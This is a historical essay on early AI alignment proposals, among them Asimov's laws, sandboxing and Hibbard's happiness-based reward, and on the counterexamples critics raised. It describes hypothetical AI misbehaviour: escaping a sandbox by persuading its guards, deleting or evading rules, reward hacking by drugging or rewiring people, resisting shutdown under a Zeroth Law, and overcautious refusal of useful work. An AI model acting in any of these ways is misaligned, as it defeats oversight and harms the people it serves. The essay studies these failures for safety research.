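# How the first simple proposals for AI alignment failed, and how views of the problem's difficulty changed

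## The problem, the first people to work on it, and the evidence they left

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its designers or users intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, defines an aligned system slightly differently, as one that behaves according to the values of a particular person or institution, or of humanity as a whole. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which describes itself as the first organisation to treat alignment as a technical problem, originally called its aim "Friendly AI". By its own account, the word "alignment" came into use more than a decade later. A chatbot that misreads a request usually does little harm. Researchers in this field worry mainly about systems more capable than the people who run them, where people may not get the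 chance to correct a mistake.

When people first think about AI alignment, they tend to propose something short, such as giving the machine the right goal, forbidding it to hurt anyone, rewarding it for making people happy, or adding an off switch. Such a proposal is a quick fix if its author presents it as enough, or nearly enough, to make an advanced AI safe. The usual reply is a counterexample, an imagined or observed case in which the machine carries out the proposal exactly as stated and the result is still bad.

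### The bottle factory

Most of the vocabulary for describing the problem comes from an example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that fills up with unsalable bottles and bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The owner wants to make a living by selling bottles, but the control program has only a count of bottles coming off the line. That count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants. Telling the program to maximise productivity amounts to giving it a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. Here the number is the bottle count, which the program makes as high as it can. The program is an optimiser, a process that searches among options (such as line speeds, shift lengths and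 orders for glass) for the ones that score highest.

Suppose shops will take 8,000 bottles a day, each bottle sold earns the owner 10 cents, and each unsold bottle costs him 20. He makes $500 a day at 5,000 bottles and $800 at 8,000. Up to this point the count and the profit rise together, so an owner who compared them would conclude that he had picked an excellent measure. At 12,000 bottles the profit is zero. At 16,000 he loses $800 a day, though the program is working correctly and this day scores higher on its utility function than any before it.

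The obvious fix is to have the program maximise profit instead of bottles, and this does cure the glut. "Just give it the right goal" sounds sufficient largely because the better goal is easy to see after any particular failure. The reasoning is also valid, because if a utility function ranks every possible outcome as the owner would, a more powerful optimiser only gets him more of what he wants.

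The difficulty is all in the "if". The rule has to be right for every outcome the machine could bring about, including those that nobody has thought of. Profit, for example, also goes up if the factory stops treating its waste water. Someone then has to get the machine to adopt that rule, rather than one that only resembles it during testing. A human manager told to make as many bottles as possible would stop when the warehouse was full, because he knows what bottles are for. People writing down a goal can easily rely on that understanding without noticing that the machine was never given it.

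Burden et al. explicitly call it an assumption that an advanced AI would behave as a utility maximiser. The assumption fits much of present practice. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its expected reward, and most other machine learning trains a system to minimise a measure of error. But humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously choose their actions by maximising anything, so a machine could presumably reach human-level ability without being a maximiser either. This weakens counterexamples that depend on a relentless maximiser, but the bottle factory example is unaffected because it needs only a program that does its job well for six months.

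### Wiener's warning and Good's proviso

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. His 1960 article grew out of a lecture he gave to American scientists in December 1959. It began with existing checkers programs that learned from their own games. Wiener reported that such a program could beat the person who had written it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that a machine can escape its maker's effective control even if it is quite stupid by human standards.

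Speed concerned Wiener most. The factory owner could have shut down the line on any afternoon of those six months, but he lacked the information to know that he should. On this view, an off switch is only as useful as its operator's knowledge of when to use it. Wiener compared the owner's situation to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly well but he cannot stand up because he receives no signal about his body's position.

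In the sentence that later writers quote most, Wiener wrote that if people use a machine too fast and too irrevocable to interfere with, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He applied this to nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games, and if the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points by sacrificing the country's survival. Wiener had no remedy. He suspected that the wish for a machine both intelligent and subservient was contradictory, as he thought the slaveholder's wish had been, because complete subservience and complete intelligence "do not go together".

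Five years later the British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In the passage that Burden et al. reproduce, he concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

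That proviso states the alignment problem and hints at a quick fix, which is to ask the machine. The abstract of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so sounding an alarm was not his main purpose. He expected the machine to run on vast artificial neural circuitry, which proved largely right.

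Good's other writings are more revealing, because they show him considering several quick fixes. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, collected the relevant passages in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which he posted under his forum name, lukeprog (2012). In 1959 Good thought it was important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1970 he was answering people who proposed to stand ready at the power supply. He wrote that it was not so simple, because the machine could recommend who its operators should be. It might choose well-paid older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. People had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they did with politicians. In 1982 he noted that philosophers had failed to settle ethics in 2,500 years, but he was still open to another quick fix, saying one could not rule out building the ultraintelligent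 machine first and asking it for the answers.

The same collection includes the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that locking such a machine up would fail. He reasoned that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would eventually find "helpful advice" to give them that would also set him free. By then, people had raised objections to giving a machine the right goal, relying on an off switch, and locking it up. Similar objections had appeared even earlier in fiction, most famously with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. But these were scattered remarks by people with other jobs. In 1970 Good had called for an association to study the question, hoping for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980, but that did not happen.

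### From mailing lists to universities

Sustained discussion began on the Extropians mailing list, which launched in 1991. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hope to radically improve the human condition through technology, and most of them were libertarians and optimists. The prominent members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, according to *A double feature on the Extropians*, an essay based on reading the list's archive. Its author was repeatedly surprised at how much of today's argument about AI risk the members had covered in 1996. In September 1998 they spent two weeks debating Vinge's essay.

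In 1999 Yudkowsky started a breakaway list. Its description, *LIST: Singularitarians*, records complaints that the Extropians neglected practical questions and that nobody in the discussion had the resources to do anything. The new list was meant to attract internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers. Another list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), followed in 2000 for people who were no longer startled by talk of superintelligent machines.

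That summer Yudkowsky, who was twenty and had no formal education beyond school, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. In its first years it was a small charity trying to build AI rather than restrain it, until Yudkowsky changed his mind about what the task involved. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he made less progress on the research than he wanted and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought it required. He taught them first on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson, and then on LessWrong, the community site that grew out of his posts. Much of the later discussion described in this report took place there.

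Universities came to the subject slowly. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, first mentioned Friendly AI at the end of 2009, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Burden et al. date the real change to 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Neural networks had begun a run of successes two years earlier, so researchers could see roughly what advanced AI might look like and start running experiments. Even so, much of the field stayed outside the universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem and perhaps gave up some of academia's strengths along with its problems.

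| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 1960 | *Science* publishes Wiener's article | Wiener |
| 1965 | Good describes the intelligence explosion | Good |
| 1991 | The Extropians mailing list opens | Muehlhauser |
| 6 February 2000 | First message on SL4 | Timelines |
| 27 July 2000 | Yudkowsky, Atkins and Stoeckel found the Singularity Institute | Timelines |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute | Burden et al. |
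| November 2006 | Overcoming Bias begins | LessWrong |
| February 2009 | LessWrong begins | LessWrong |
| 30 January 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI | Timelines |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* appears; academic work grows | Burden et al. |
| 2020 | MIRI's leaders lose confidence that existing research will succeed in time | MIRI |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | MIRI |

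### Two claims and the evidence for them

Read from top to bottom, the table may seem to show that clever people start with simple answers, run into counterexamples and gradually learn how hard the problem is. That story contains two claims. The first is that the same few simple proposals keep coming back, and each meets a counterexample that somebody has already described. The second is that people who keep working on the problem come to think it is harder than they did at first.

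Either claim could be true without the other. Newcomers might keep suggesting off switches while experienced researchers grew steadily more optimistic. "Harder" is also ambiguous. A researcher may decide that the technical problem is worse than she thought and still lower her estimate of the chance of disaster, because thousands of people now work on it. A proposal that critics dismissed quickly but that later worked, at least in part, would count against the first claim. People who worked on the problem for years and became more optimistic would count against the second.

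Archived exchanges are the best evidence of who said what before anyone knew how things would turn out, but they have gaps. Muehlhauser wrote that the Extropians' posts from before 1998 were private by agreement. Wei Dai, another veteran of the list, replied that the archive contained posts from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. The list's first years are still missing. Changes in vocabulary also make the archives harder to search. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an essay by a long-time member of the field, describes how "AI safety" and "AI alignment" have swapped places in popularity and respectability within a few years.

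Only a memoir can explain why its author changed his mind, but hindsight can distort the account. MIRI now says that its founders set out to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its early tax filings, quoted in Timelines, say its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The two statements are compatible, but the first alone makes the founders look more careless than the second does. Sandberg (2024) is franker than most about this problem, and warns at the start of *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that his account of the Oxford institute is neither unbiased nor complete. Later historians also make mistakes. Burden et al. date the Singularity Institute's change of name to 2012, but MIRI (2013) announced it the following year, after selling its annual conference in December 2012.

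A thought experiment can show that a proposal, as worded, permits a terrible outcome, but not how likely that outcome is. Proofs are certain, but they apply only to systems that meet their assumptions, and real systems may not. Experiments and deployed products provide evidence of what actually happened, though a failure in a system that people can easily switch off and retrain may be a poor guide to one they can't. Reports on newcomers mostly come from people who teach or recruit them and who already believe the problem is hard.

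Surveys and stated estimates come closest to measuring opinion, but their results depend heavily on who is asked. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 experts and found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. Seventeen interviews can show that experts disagree, but they are too few to show what share of the field is on each side or which way opinion is moving.

Selection bias weakens nearly all of this evidence. Suppose a hundred people read about the problem in 2001, and after a year's thought fifty consider it harder than they had expected and fifty consider it easy or unreal. The worried fifty join mailing lists, write essays and look for jobs in the field. Most of the others go back to what they were doing and leave no record. A survey of the field ten years later would find that almost everyone in it had grown more worried, although the original hundred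 had split evenly.

The way the field recruits gives grounds for this concern. According to Timelines, the Singularity Institute in 2009 called LessWrong a key place to find recruits, and many of the institute's visiting fellows had first heard of it there. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which studies the community's forums and career advice among other things, argues that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. If so, the community's arguments had already persuaded the people best placed to describe how views change. The bias may also run in the opposite direction, because people who decide that the problem is hopeless have a reason to leave too, and AI companies presumably prefer to hire safety researchers who think the work can succeed.

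## Archived exchanges: hard-wired laws and machines rewarded for human happiness, 1999 to 2012

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are probably the best-known quick fix, although he invented them for short stories. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. The third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two.

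Asimov's plots usually depend on the laws going wrong. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot receives a casual order to fetch material from a dangerous spot. Because the robot was expensive, its makers had strengthened the third law, that it must protect itself, so it keeps circling at the distance where that law and the order balance. Some readers still took the laws as an engineering proposal, and a few argued for it on the mailing lists.

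### The Extropians thread of November 1999

In the summer of 1999 Rak Razam told the list about a new flatmate who saw the laws as the "be all and end all" of making machines benevolent. Razam disliked the idea, mainly because it seemed to enslave humanity's evolutionary offspring. On 6 July Yudkowsky (1999) replied that the laws were "a really, really bad idea" and linked to a long design document on his website. The flatmate did not post in the thread. People who proposed an answer in conversation but never joined a list appear in the archives only when someone else mentions them.

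In November Ross Finlayson proposed on the list that every AI have something like Asimov's laws built into a "non-alternative hard-wired framework" and run in a sandbox, a sealed environment that stops a program from affecting anything outside it. Dan Fabulich asked how Finlayson would like it if somebody a lot stupider put him in a sandbox and hard-wired him to serve. John Thomas (1999) quoted them both and added the example of Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, in which robots ordered to protect people from harm make human life meaningless by removing every risk.

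Fabulich's objection is moral and would apply even if the laws worked perfectly. Thomas's example is more relevant to whether they would work. Williamson's robots do what the second half of the first law requires, and the result is bad because nobody told them how much safety people want.

Fabulich also passed on an engineering argument from Yudkowsky's website. A law takes more than one line of code, because the designer also needs code to stop the AI from editing the law, ignoring it, and so on. Yudkowsky concluded that handling these coercions would take "a considerably more intelligent AI" than the one they restrained. The argument assumes that the AI's other goals conflict with the law, since an AI that wanted what the law required would have no reason to edit it.

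That evening Finlayson (1999) called the laws well-founded and promised to read Yudkowsky's case against them. He wrote again 46 minutes later, still in favour. He had found Yudkowsky's "Prime Directive" for designers, which was never to let "arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals" into an AI. He thought this rational, but described how it could fail. A large distributed AI would use its power to get more computing resources and would compete with people for them. It might then conclude, truthfully and logically, that it would be better off without people, and eliminate them. Finlayson therefore wanted designers to add the preservation of humanity separately.

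This is an early statement of what researchers later called instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources. The only person in the thread defending Asimov made it against a proposal of Yudkowsky's. His own remedies were weaker. He suggested persuading the machine, as one would a toddler, that good behaviour was in its interest, and preventing it from inspecting part of its own program.

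Yudkowsky joined in the next day. He was almost certain that any superintelligence could get out of a sandbox by talking to its creators, because it could change the reasoning or emotions behind any oath its guard had sworn. Vinge had made a similar point in 1993. But Yudkowsky also called the question irrelevant. A superintelligence without a sandbox would be easier to build, and "that's exactly what I intend to do", so he or somebody else would build one first. He thought the same of Asimov's laws. Humanity would have to face an unrestrained superintelligence sooner or later, and he saw no reason to "play with fire" to delay that by a few years.

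In this message, Yudkowsky already made two of the standard objections to quick fixes, but he used them to argue for going ahead without restraints. A reader who knows his later work could easily mistake the message for an early warning.

### What it costs to make a first law precise

Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, had already tried to turn the first law into something a program could follow. *The First Law of Robotics* describes "softbots", software agents that carry out orders on a computer. In one example, a user tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

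They replaced the word "harm" with conditions that somebody writes down in advance. An instruction called *dont-disturb* names a condition, and every instance of it that is true at the start must still be true after each step of the agent's plan. In the disk example, the condition is that each file is either on backup tape or still on the disk.

Suppose the softbot considers deleting a file called paper.tex that has no tape copy. The deletion would break the condition, so the planner tries four repairs:

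1. It can ignore the conflict if the bad effect was already true at the start. Here it wasn't, because the file exists.
2. If the action has the bad effect only in certain circumstances, it can make sure that those circumstances don't arise. Deletion always removes the file, so this fails too.
3. It can arrange for the condition to hold anyway, by copying the file to tape first.
4. It can refuse to use the action and look for another plan.

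A weaker instruction, *restore*, requires the agent to clean up after itself by the end of the plan, for example by recompressing the files it has opened. *Dont-disturb* overrides orders, as Asimov's first law overrides his second, and orders override *restore*.

The method takes little computation, because the time for each check grows only with the number of effects an action has and the length of the condition. But the guarantee holds only if the agent knows the starting state completely, nothing else changes the world, and every action has exactly predictable effects. It also covers only the conditions somebody has thought to write down. As worded, the condition about files would let the softbot free up space by emptying paper.tex and leaving a zero-length file under the same name. A user who noticed this could add a condition about the file's contents.

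The clause about inaction gave Weld and Etzioni the most trouble. They sketched an agent that would also stop other people from violating the conditions, but explained that it would be a nuisance. Because it would not know what those people were trying to do, it might tidy up while someone was still working. If it could not fully observe the world, it might turn down useful jobs and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

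Leaving the clause out also creates a problem, which Asimov had explored in "Little Lost Robot". A character in that story worries that a robot without the clause could put someone in danger, breaking no law because it knew it could prevent the harm, and then do nothing.

Weld and Etzioni called their paper a "call to arms" and said it raised more questions than it answered. None of the 1999 messages described above mentions it, although it dealt with the same law in far more detail.

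### A campaign in 2004 and the same question in 2011

By 2004 the Singularity Institute publicly opposed the laws. It planned a website to coincide with Twentieth Century Fox's release of *I, Robot*, a film based on Asimov's stories. In its appeal for volunteers, *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), the institute called the laws "a popular view of how to construct moral AI" and said it wanted to continue Asimov's own tradition of criticising them. The day before the film opened, the institute's executive director, Tyler Emerson, said in *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (2004) that the constraints in the film appeared "extremely dangerous". These texts are weak evidence of how many people believed in the laws, because neither gives any figures and an organisation that campaigns against an idea has an interest in calling it popular.

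The campaign set off a discussion on the Extropians' list about wording. Mike Lorrey argued that an advanced AI might decide it was no longer a robot but a god, and so not bound by the laws of robotics. Adrian Tymes (2004) replied that this was easy to fix by having each machine's law refer to "this unit" instead of "a robot". But his revised law still contained the words "harm" and "human being", and he added in brackets that everything depended on their definitions.

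Tymes also recalled the "Zeroth Law" of Asimov's later stories, which puts the good of humanity above the good of any individual. An AI that thought its own deactivation would be among the greatest possible harms to humanity could use that law to justify acting first against anyone who might switch it off. Even if it only got that person fired, it would be resisting its operators on the basis of a law meant to protect people.

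Seven years later a LessWrong member asked, in *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* (2011), where to find the arguments against rules like Asimov's. The member assumed that a standard rebuttal existed but had not found it after skimming the obvious articles. The objections were at least twelve years old by then, but they were scattered through mailing lists and long documents, which may be part of why people kept asking.

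The first answer was that an AI built to maximise a utility function would try to get around any rule that got in its way. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible, with a rule limiting it to 10,000 a day, could delete the rule or build other paperclip machines without it. It could also make giant paperclips that later break into millions of small ones, or spin the Earth faster to shorten the day. The last two tricks obey the rule as written, so protecting the rule from tampering would not stop them.

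Several people defended safeguards. One pointed out that designers can put a safeguard inside the utility function, for instance by having the AI consult humans whenever it calculates a suspiciously high utility. On this view, we should ask how much a safeguard changes the probability of disaster. Another asked why the machine would treat paperclips as its real aim and the limit as a mere constraint, when it could just as easily do the reverse.

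The reply to that question improved on the original objection by arguing that the machine has no "real" aim and will exploit loose wording in any part of its instructions. If "paperclip" means anything with the right shape, the machine will make microscopic ones. If the rule says "don't murder", it may encase everyone in a solid block, still alive but unable to interfere. After a long argument, two participants discovered they agreed that whatever people care about should go into the goal itself.

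That means giving up on separate laws and going back to the search for the right goal. It also limits the obstacle argument, which shows only that a machine has reason to work around a rule its goal leaves out. A limit inside the goal would have to fail in some other way, and the thread described two possibilities. A machine rewarded for making at most ten paperclips a day might still wipe out life to protect its future production, or it might use up every available resource checking that it had stayed within the limit.

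### A machine that wants people to be happy

Bill Hibbard, a computer visualisation scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had given up on laws ten years earlier. He later said that Asimov's laws had "unresolvable ambiguities". The publication list of his SSEC Machine Intelligence Project includes a 2002 paper called "Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines".

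In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed building emotions into machines. The first step was to train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. The second was to hard-wire what they had learned into more intelligent machines as a reward, positive when people are happy and negative when unhappy. The more intelligent machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and treat the predictions as part of the reward. Hibbard hoped this would produce a machine whose "primary, innate emotion is unconditional love for all humans".

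Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about reinforcement learning on SL4 in December 2002, but their main exchange began on 9 May 2003, when Hibbard criticized the Singularity Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) worried most that companies would build AIs that valued profit and governments would build AIs that valued power, unless a public movement forced them to do otherwise. He also complained that the guidelines left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined, as critics of Asimov had complained about "harm".

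Yudkowsky (2003) conceded the second point the next day, calling *Creating Friendly AI*, the long design document behind the guidelines, "confessedly incomplete". But he thought Hibbard was wrong about the main danger. He argued that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and he was more afraid of someone getting the definitions wrong and building an AI that did something they had not expected.

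Hibbard answered that he had never said safe AI was easy. He believed that simple measures of happiness would be enough to start with because learning would add to them, just as a baby first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and later comes to value many other things about her.

Later that month Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would help. On 29 May Hibbard proposed requiring any learning machine above a certain computing power, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, to have "human happiness" as its only initial reward. Experts in human behaviour would train the program that recognised happiness. Hibbard suggested enforcing the rule with inspections and with controls built into powerful chips.

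Yudkowsky replied the same day with two counterexamples. "Euphoride", an imaginary drug, would satisfy the rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the system would appear to work as long as the AI lacked the physical ability to replace people.

A different part of the proposal fails in each case. The AI uses the drug to change the state of real people, but it uses the mannequins to replace people and exploit the program that recognises them. Even a very good program could fail if the AI adds up all the happiness it finds. One quintillion mannequins would outnumber the roughly 6.3 billion people alive in 2003 by about 160 million to one. If the program scored each mannequin at only a millionth of a happy person, together they would still score about 160 times as much as all of humanity.

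On 30 May Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would not behave so crudely. He said it would build a model of the world that linked human happiness to family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness to drug addiction and other things. He wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

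That example is flawed because Hibbard presumably already wanted his wife to be well. A machine rewarded only for the sound could have just as good a model of her and use that model to find the easiest way to produce the sound.

### The smiley-face dispute

In June 2006 Yudkowsky asked the lists for comments on a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom was editing. In the chapter, he quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of a technical failure. He also described a neural network that the US Army had supposedly trained to spot camouflaged tanks. In the story, all the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise cloudy weather. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had never found an original source for this story. In the chapter, he asked whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" if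 a superintelligence ran on such a program.

On 5 June Hibbard (2006) sent three complaints. He said he had never proposed using the Army's kind of neural network. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser better than any human, and that "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" would certainly not fool it. He also said he had changed his proposal in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning what happiness looks like. In the new version, one set of processes would learn to recognise people and their happiness, using people's agreement as its reward, and another would choose actions that produced happiness as the first set defined it.

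Yudkowsky (2006) explained the next day why he had singled Hibbard out. The book's editors wanted him to quote particular people, but most people with such views had expressed them in conversation or in hasty emails, which he thought it unfair to treat like published work. His other reason was that the proposal had appeared in a "peer-reviewed AI journal". This is doubtful, because Hibbard described the piece as a column and it ran in *Computer Graphics*. The first reason matters more to anyone using these archives, because it implies that Hibbard's proposal is the best-documented quick fix of the period partly because he published it under his own name.

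Yudkowsky then argued that Hibbard was imagining an AI that receives a program, looks it over and hands it back if the program would do something silly. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. In his view, the AI is at first too weak to cover a galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody can teach it that they don't count as human happiness. By the time it is able to, its trainers' frowns carry little weight against a vast number of tiny smiles. He admitted that he too had judged stupidity by distance from his own goals, a habit he had "lingered in for some years".

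Hibbard accepted part of this on 7 June. He repudiated the hard-wired recognition of happiness but kept long-term human happiness as the reward. He also asked Yudkowsky to say whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness, since a machine that couldn't tell a smiley face from a person had failed at intelligence. Hibbard then listed six conditions for a fair test:

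1. The AI recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning how to do so.
2. It counts each dead person as maximally unhappy.
3. It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason to change their number.
4. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness.
5. It has a model of what makes each person happy in the long term.
6. It has a model of how people's interactions affect their happiness.

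This proposal is much stronger than the one from 2001. The first condition excludes mannequins, and averaging removes the advantage of larger numbers. The second condition stops the AI from improving its score by killing unhappy people. But nothing on the list stops it from changing the people who are already there.

Within a day, Robin Lee Powell, another member of SL4, pointed out that the AI could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that the AI should aim at "long-term life satisfaction" rather than immediate pleasure. Powell replied that leaving the pleasure centres on would count as long-term satisfaction, and that if it didn't, the AI could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard responded that most people would not regard someone in that state as satisfied with life. He said the AI would share people's ideas of a satisfying life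 and keep relearning them as people changed.

That answer leaves a gap, because an AI whose standard follows people as they change can change the standard by changing people. Hibbard introduced continual learning to make the proposal safer, and it does help a machine keep up with a changing world. But it also lets a sufficiently capable machine make people easier to satisfy and then learn that they are satisfied.

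On 12 June Yudkowsky dismissed the six conditions as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic and returned to the smiley faces with a better argument. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human smile, since any program can tell that two images differ by comparing their pixels. But he asked which of them the AI would classify as a good example, and the images don't contain that information.

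Suppose the trainers label three human smiles as positive and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and cars as negative. "A smiling human being" fits these labels, and so does "anything with an upturned mouth". The two rules give different answers only when the AI meets a smiley face, which the trainers never showed it. If it later meets ten kinds of object absent from its training, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label them as positive or negative, all of which fit the original examples. Which one the AI chooses depends on how it generalises from its examples, and more computing power does not reveal which one the trainers had in mind.

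On 15 June Hibbard accepted one correction, agreeing that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize". But he thought that human consensus solved the problem. He argued that people agree almost unanimously that a tiny smiley face is not a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument, pointing out that such a machine has to classify what counts as agreement, and might count tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard could reply that people also agree about speakers, but something would still have to make the machine follow that consensus.

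Hibbard also published a summary of his case, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006). In it, he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person. He said this showed a "preference for drama over reason", since even simple neural networks could learn the difference. That is true if the designers think to include correctly labeled smiley faces in the training examples.

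Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Magical Categories" is the best-known statement of his side, but its central argument was already in the message of 12 June 2006. The essay added a harder case, in which Hibbard's machine has learned exactly what he would call a human smile. The machine would behave well while it was weak, because pleasing its programmers would be its only way to get smiles. Once it was strong enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. Yudkowsky also argued that people underestimate how complicated their concepts are, because they settle borderline cases by consulting their own values without noticing.

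One anonymous commenter agreed with Yudkowsky's general point but thought his famous smiley-face example was among the worst he could have chosen. The commenter thought an AI that made everybody content by putting a drug in the water supply would have been more plausible. Yudkowsky's example in 2003 had involved a drug, but he later switched to smiley faces, which were more vivid and easier to dismiss.

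Neither man proved his case on the narrow point about smiley faces. Yudkowsky showed that the training examples are consistent with the wrong rule, but not that a real learning system would learn it. Hibbard showed that a superintelligence could draw the distinction, but Yudkowsky had already granted this. They also spent most of their effort on a version of the proposal that Hibbard had abandoned, and only a few messages dealt with Powell's objection to the newer version.

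### Hibbard's retraction and what replaced the proposal

Hibbard had partly changed his view by the spring of 2012, when he debated Muehlhauser by email. In the *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he still maintained that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser answered that a machine could be able to learn those values without wanting to act on them. Hibbard acknowledged that recent papers had found problems with reinforcement learning and said he had no proof of a solution. He attributed their disagreement about the size of the technical problem to different intuitions.

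That September, Hibbard (2012) published a short retraction, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He wrote that an AI of the kind he had proposed would increase its reward by altering people to make their long-term life satisfaction easier to achieve. He described this as one case of a general problem with reinforcement learning, and credited Marcus Hutter's 2005 book and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. He rejected the smiley-face charge, saying that he had already explained why it was wrong and that his admission of the "true error" made it moot.

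The archives show that other people had come close to the true error much earlier. In Yudkowsky's drug case of May 2003, the AI alters people so that they register as happy. Powell's case of June 2006 is closer still, because it deals with long-term satisfaction, the goal that Hibbard named in his retraction. Hibbard answered both at the time, but in 2012 he credited work in the mathematical theory of AI, the field in which he was by then publishing. Powell objected six years before the retraction, but the messages don't show whether his objection influenced it.

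Hibbard proposed the replacement in a conference paper the same year, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). He observed that people can't write their own values down accurately, and suggested that a machine might learn them instead. Translation programs that learned from large samples of real language had already done better than rules written by linguists. But learning values accurately takes a powerful AI, which can't be made safe until those values are known. Hibbard tried to solve this circular problem by splitting the AI into two stages.

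The first stage only learns. It observes people and the world for a fixed period and then looks for the program that best explains its record of observations. For each candidate program q, it multiplies the probability that q would produce the record h by 4^(−|q|), where |q| is the length of the program in bits, and it picks the program with the highest result:

P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|)

Each extra bit in a program divides the second factor by four, so a longer program scores higher only if it predicts the record much better. A program that simply lists the whole record has some length of n bits and a score of 4^(−n). No program longer than n bits can match that score, even if it predicts everything perfectly, so the AI can ignore longer programs and the search is finite.

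Hibbard proved that this first stage would report its model accurately and do nothing else. The record is complete before the calculation starts, so no action can improve the score by changing the record. The first stage also does not predict what people will do with its report.

In the second stage, the AI acts in the world, using a utility function built from the model. A simulated version of every living person explores each possible future and rates it between 0 and 1. The AI adjusts these ratings so that an improvement counts for more when it goes to someone with a low rating, then averages them.

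Hibbard's AI scores a possible future by how people rate it now, rather than by how they would rate it once they were living in it. Suppose a woman rates her present life at 0.6, and the AI could alter her brain so that she would be perfectly content to stare at a wall. Her altered self would rate that life at 1.0, so an AI that used future ratings would raise its score by altering her. If her present self rates that life at 0.05, the alteration lowers the score of Hibbard's AI, which therefore has no reason to carry it out. For a similar reason, the AI uses a fixed list of the people alive when it starts, so it gains nothing by creating new people who are easier to please.

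This holds people's values fixed, which answers the objection that Powell had raised and Hibbard now accepted. But values change and new people are born, so Hibbard thought the AI should update its utility function from time to time. He acknowledged that these updates carried risks and that existing proofs about AIs keeping their goals would not cover them.

He also acknowledged that he could not prove the second stage would avoid all unintended behaviour, that the simulated people would be looking at a future instead of living in it, and that he had no practical way to run the calculations. The first stage depends on "many safe, human-level surrogate AI agents" to talk to people on its behalf. A designer would therefore need safe human-level AIs before starting, and building those is a large part of the original problem.

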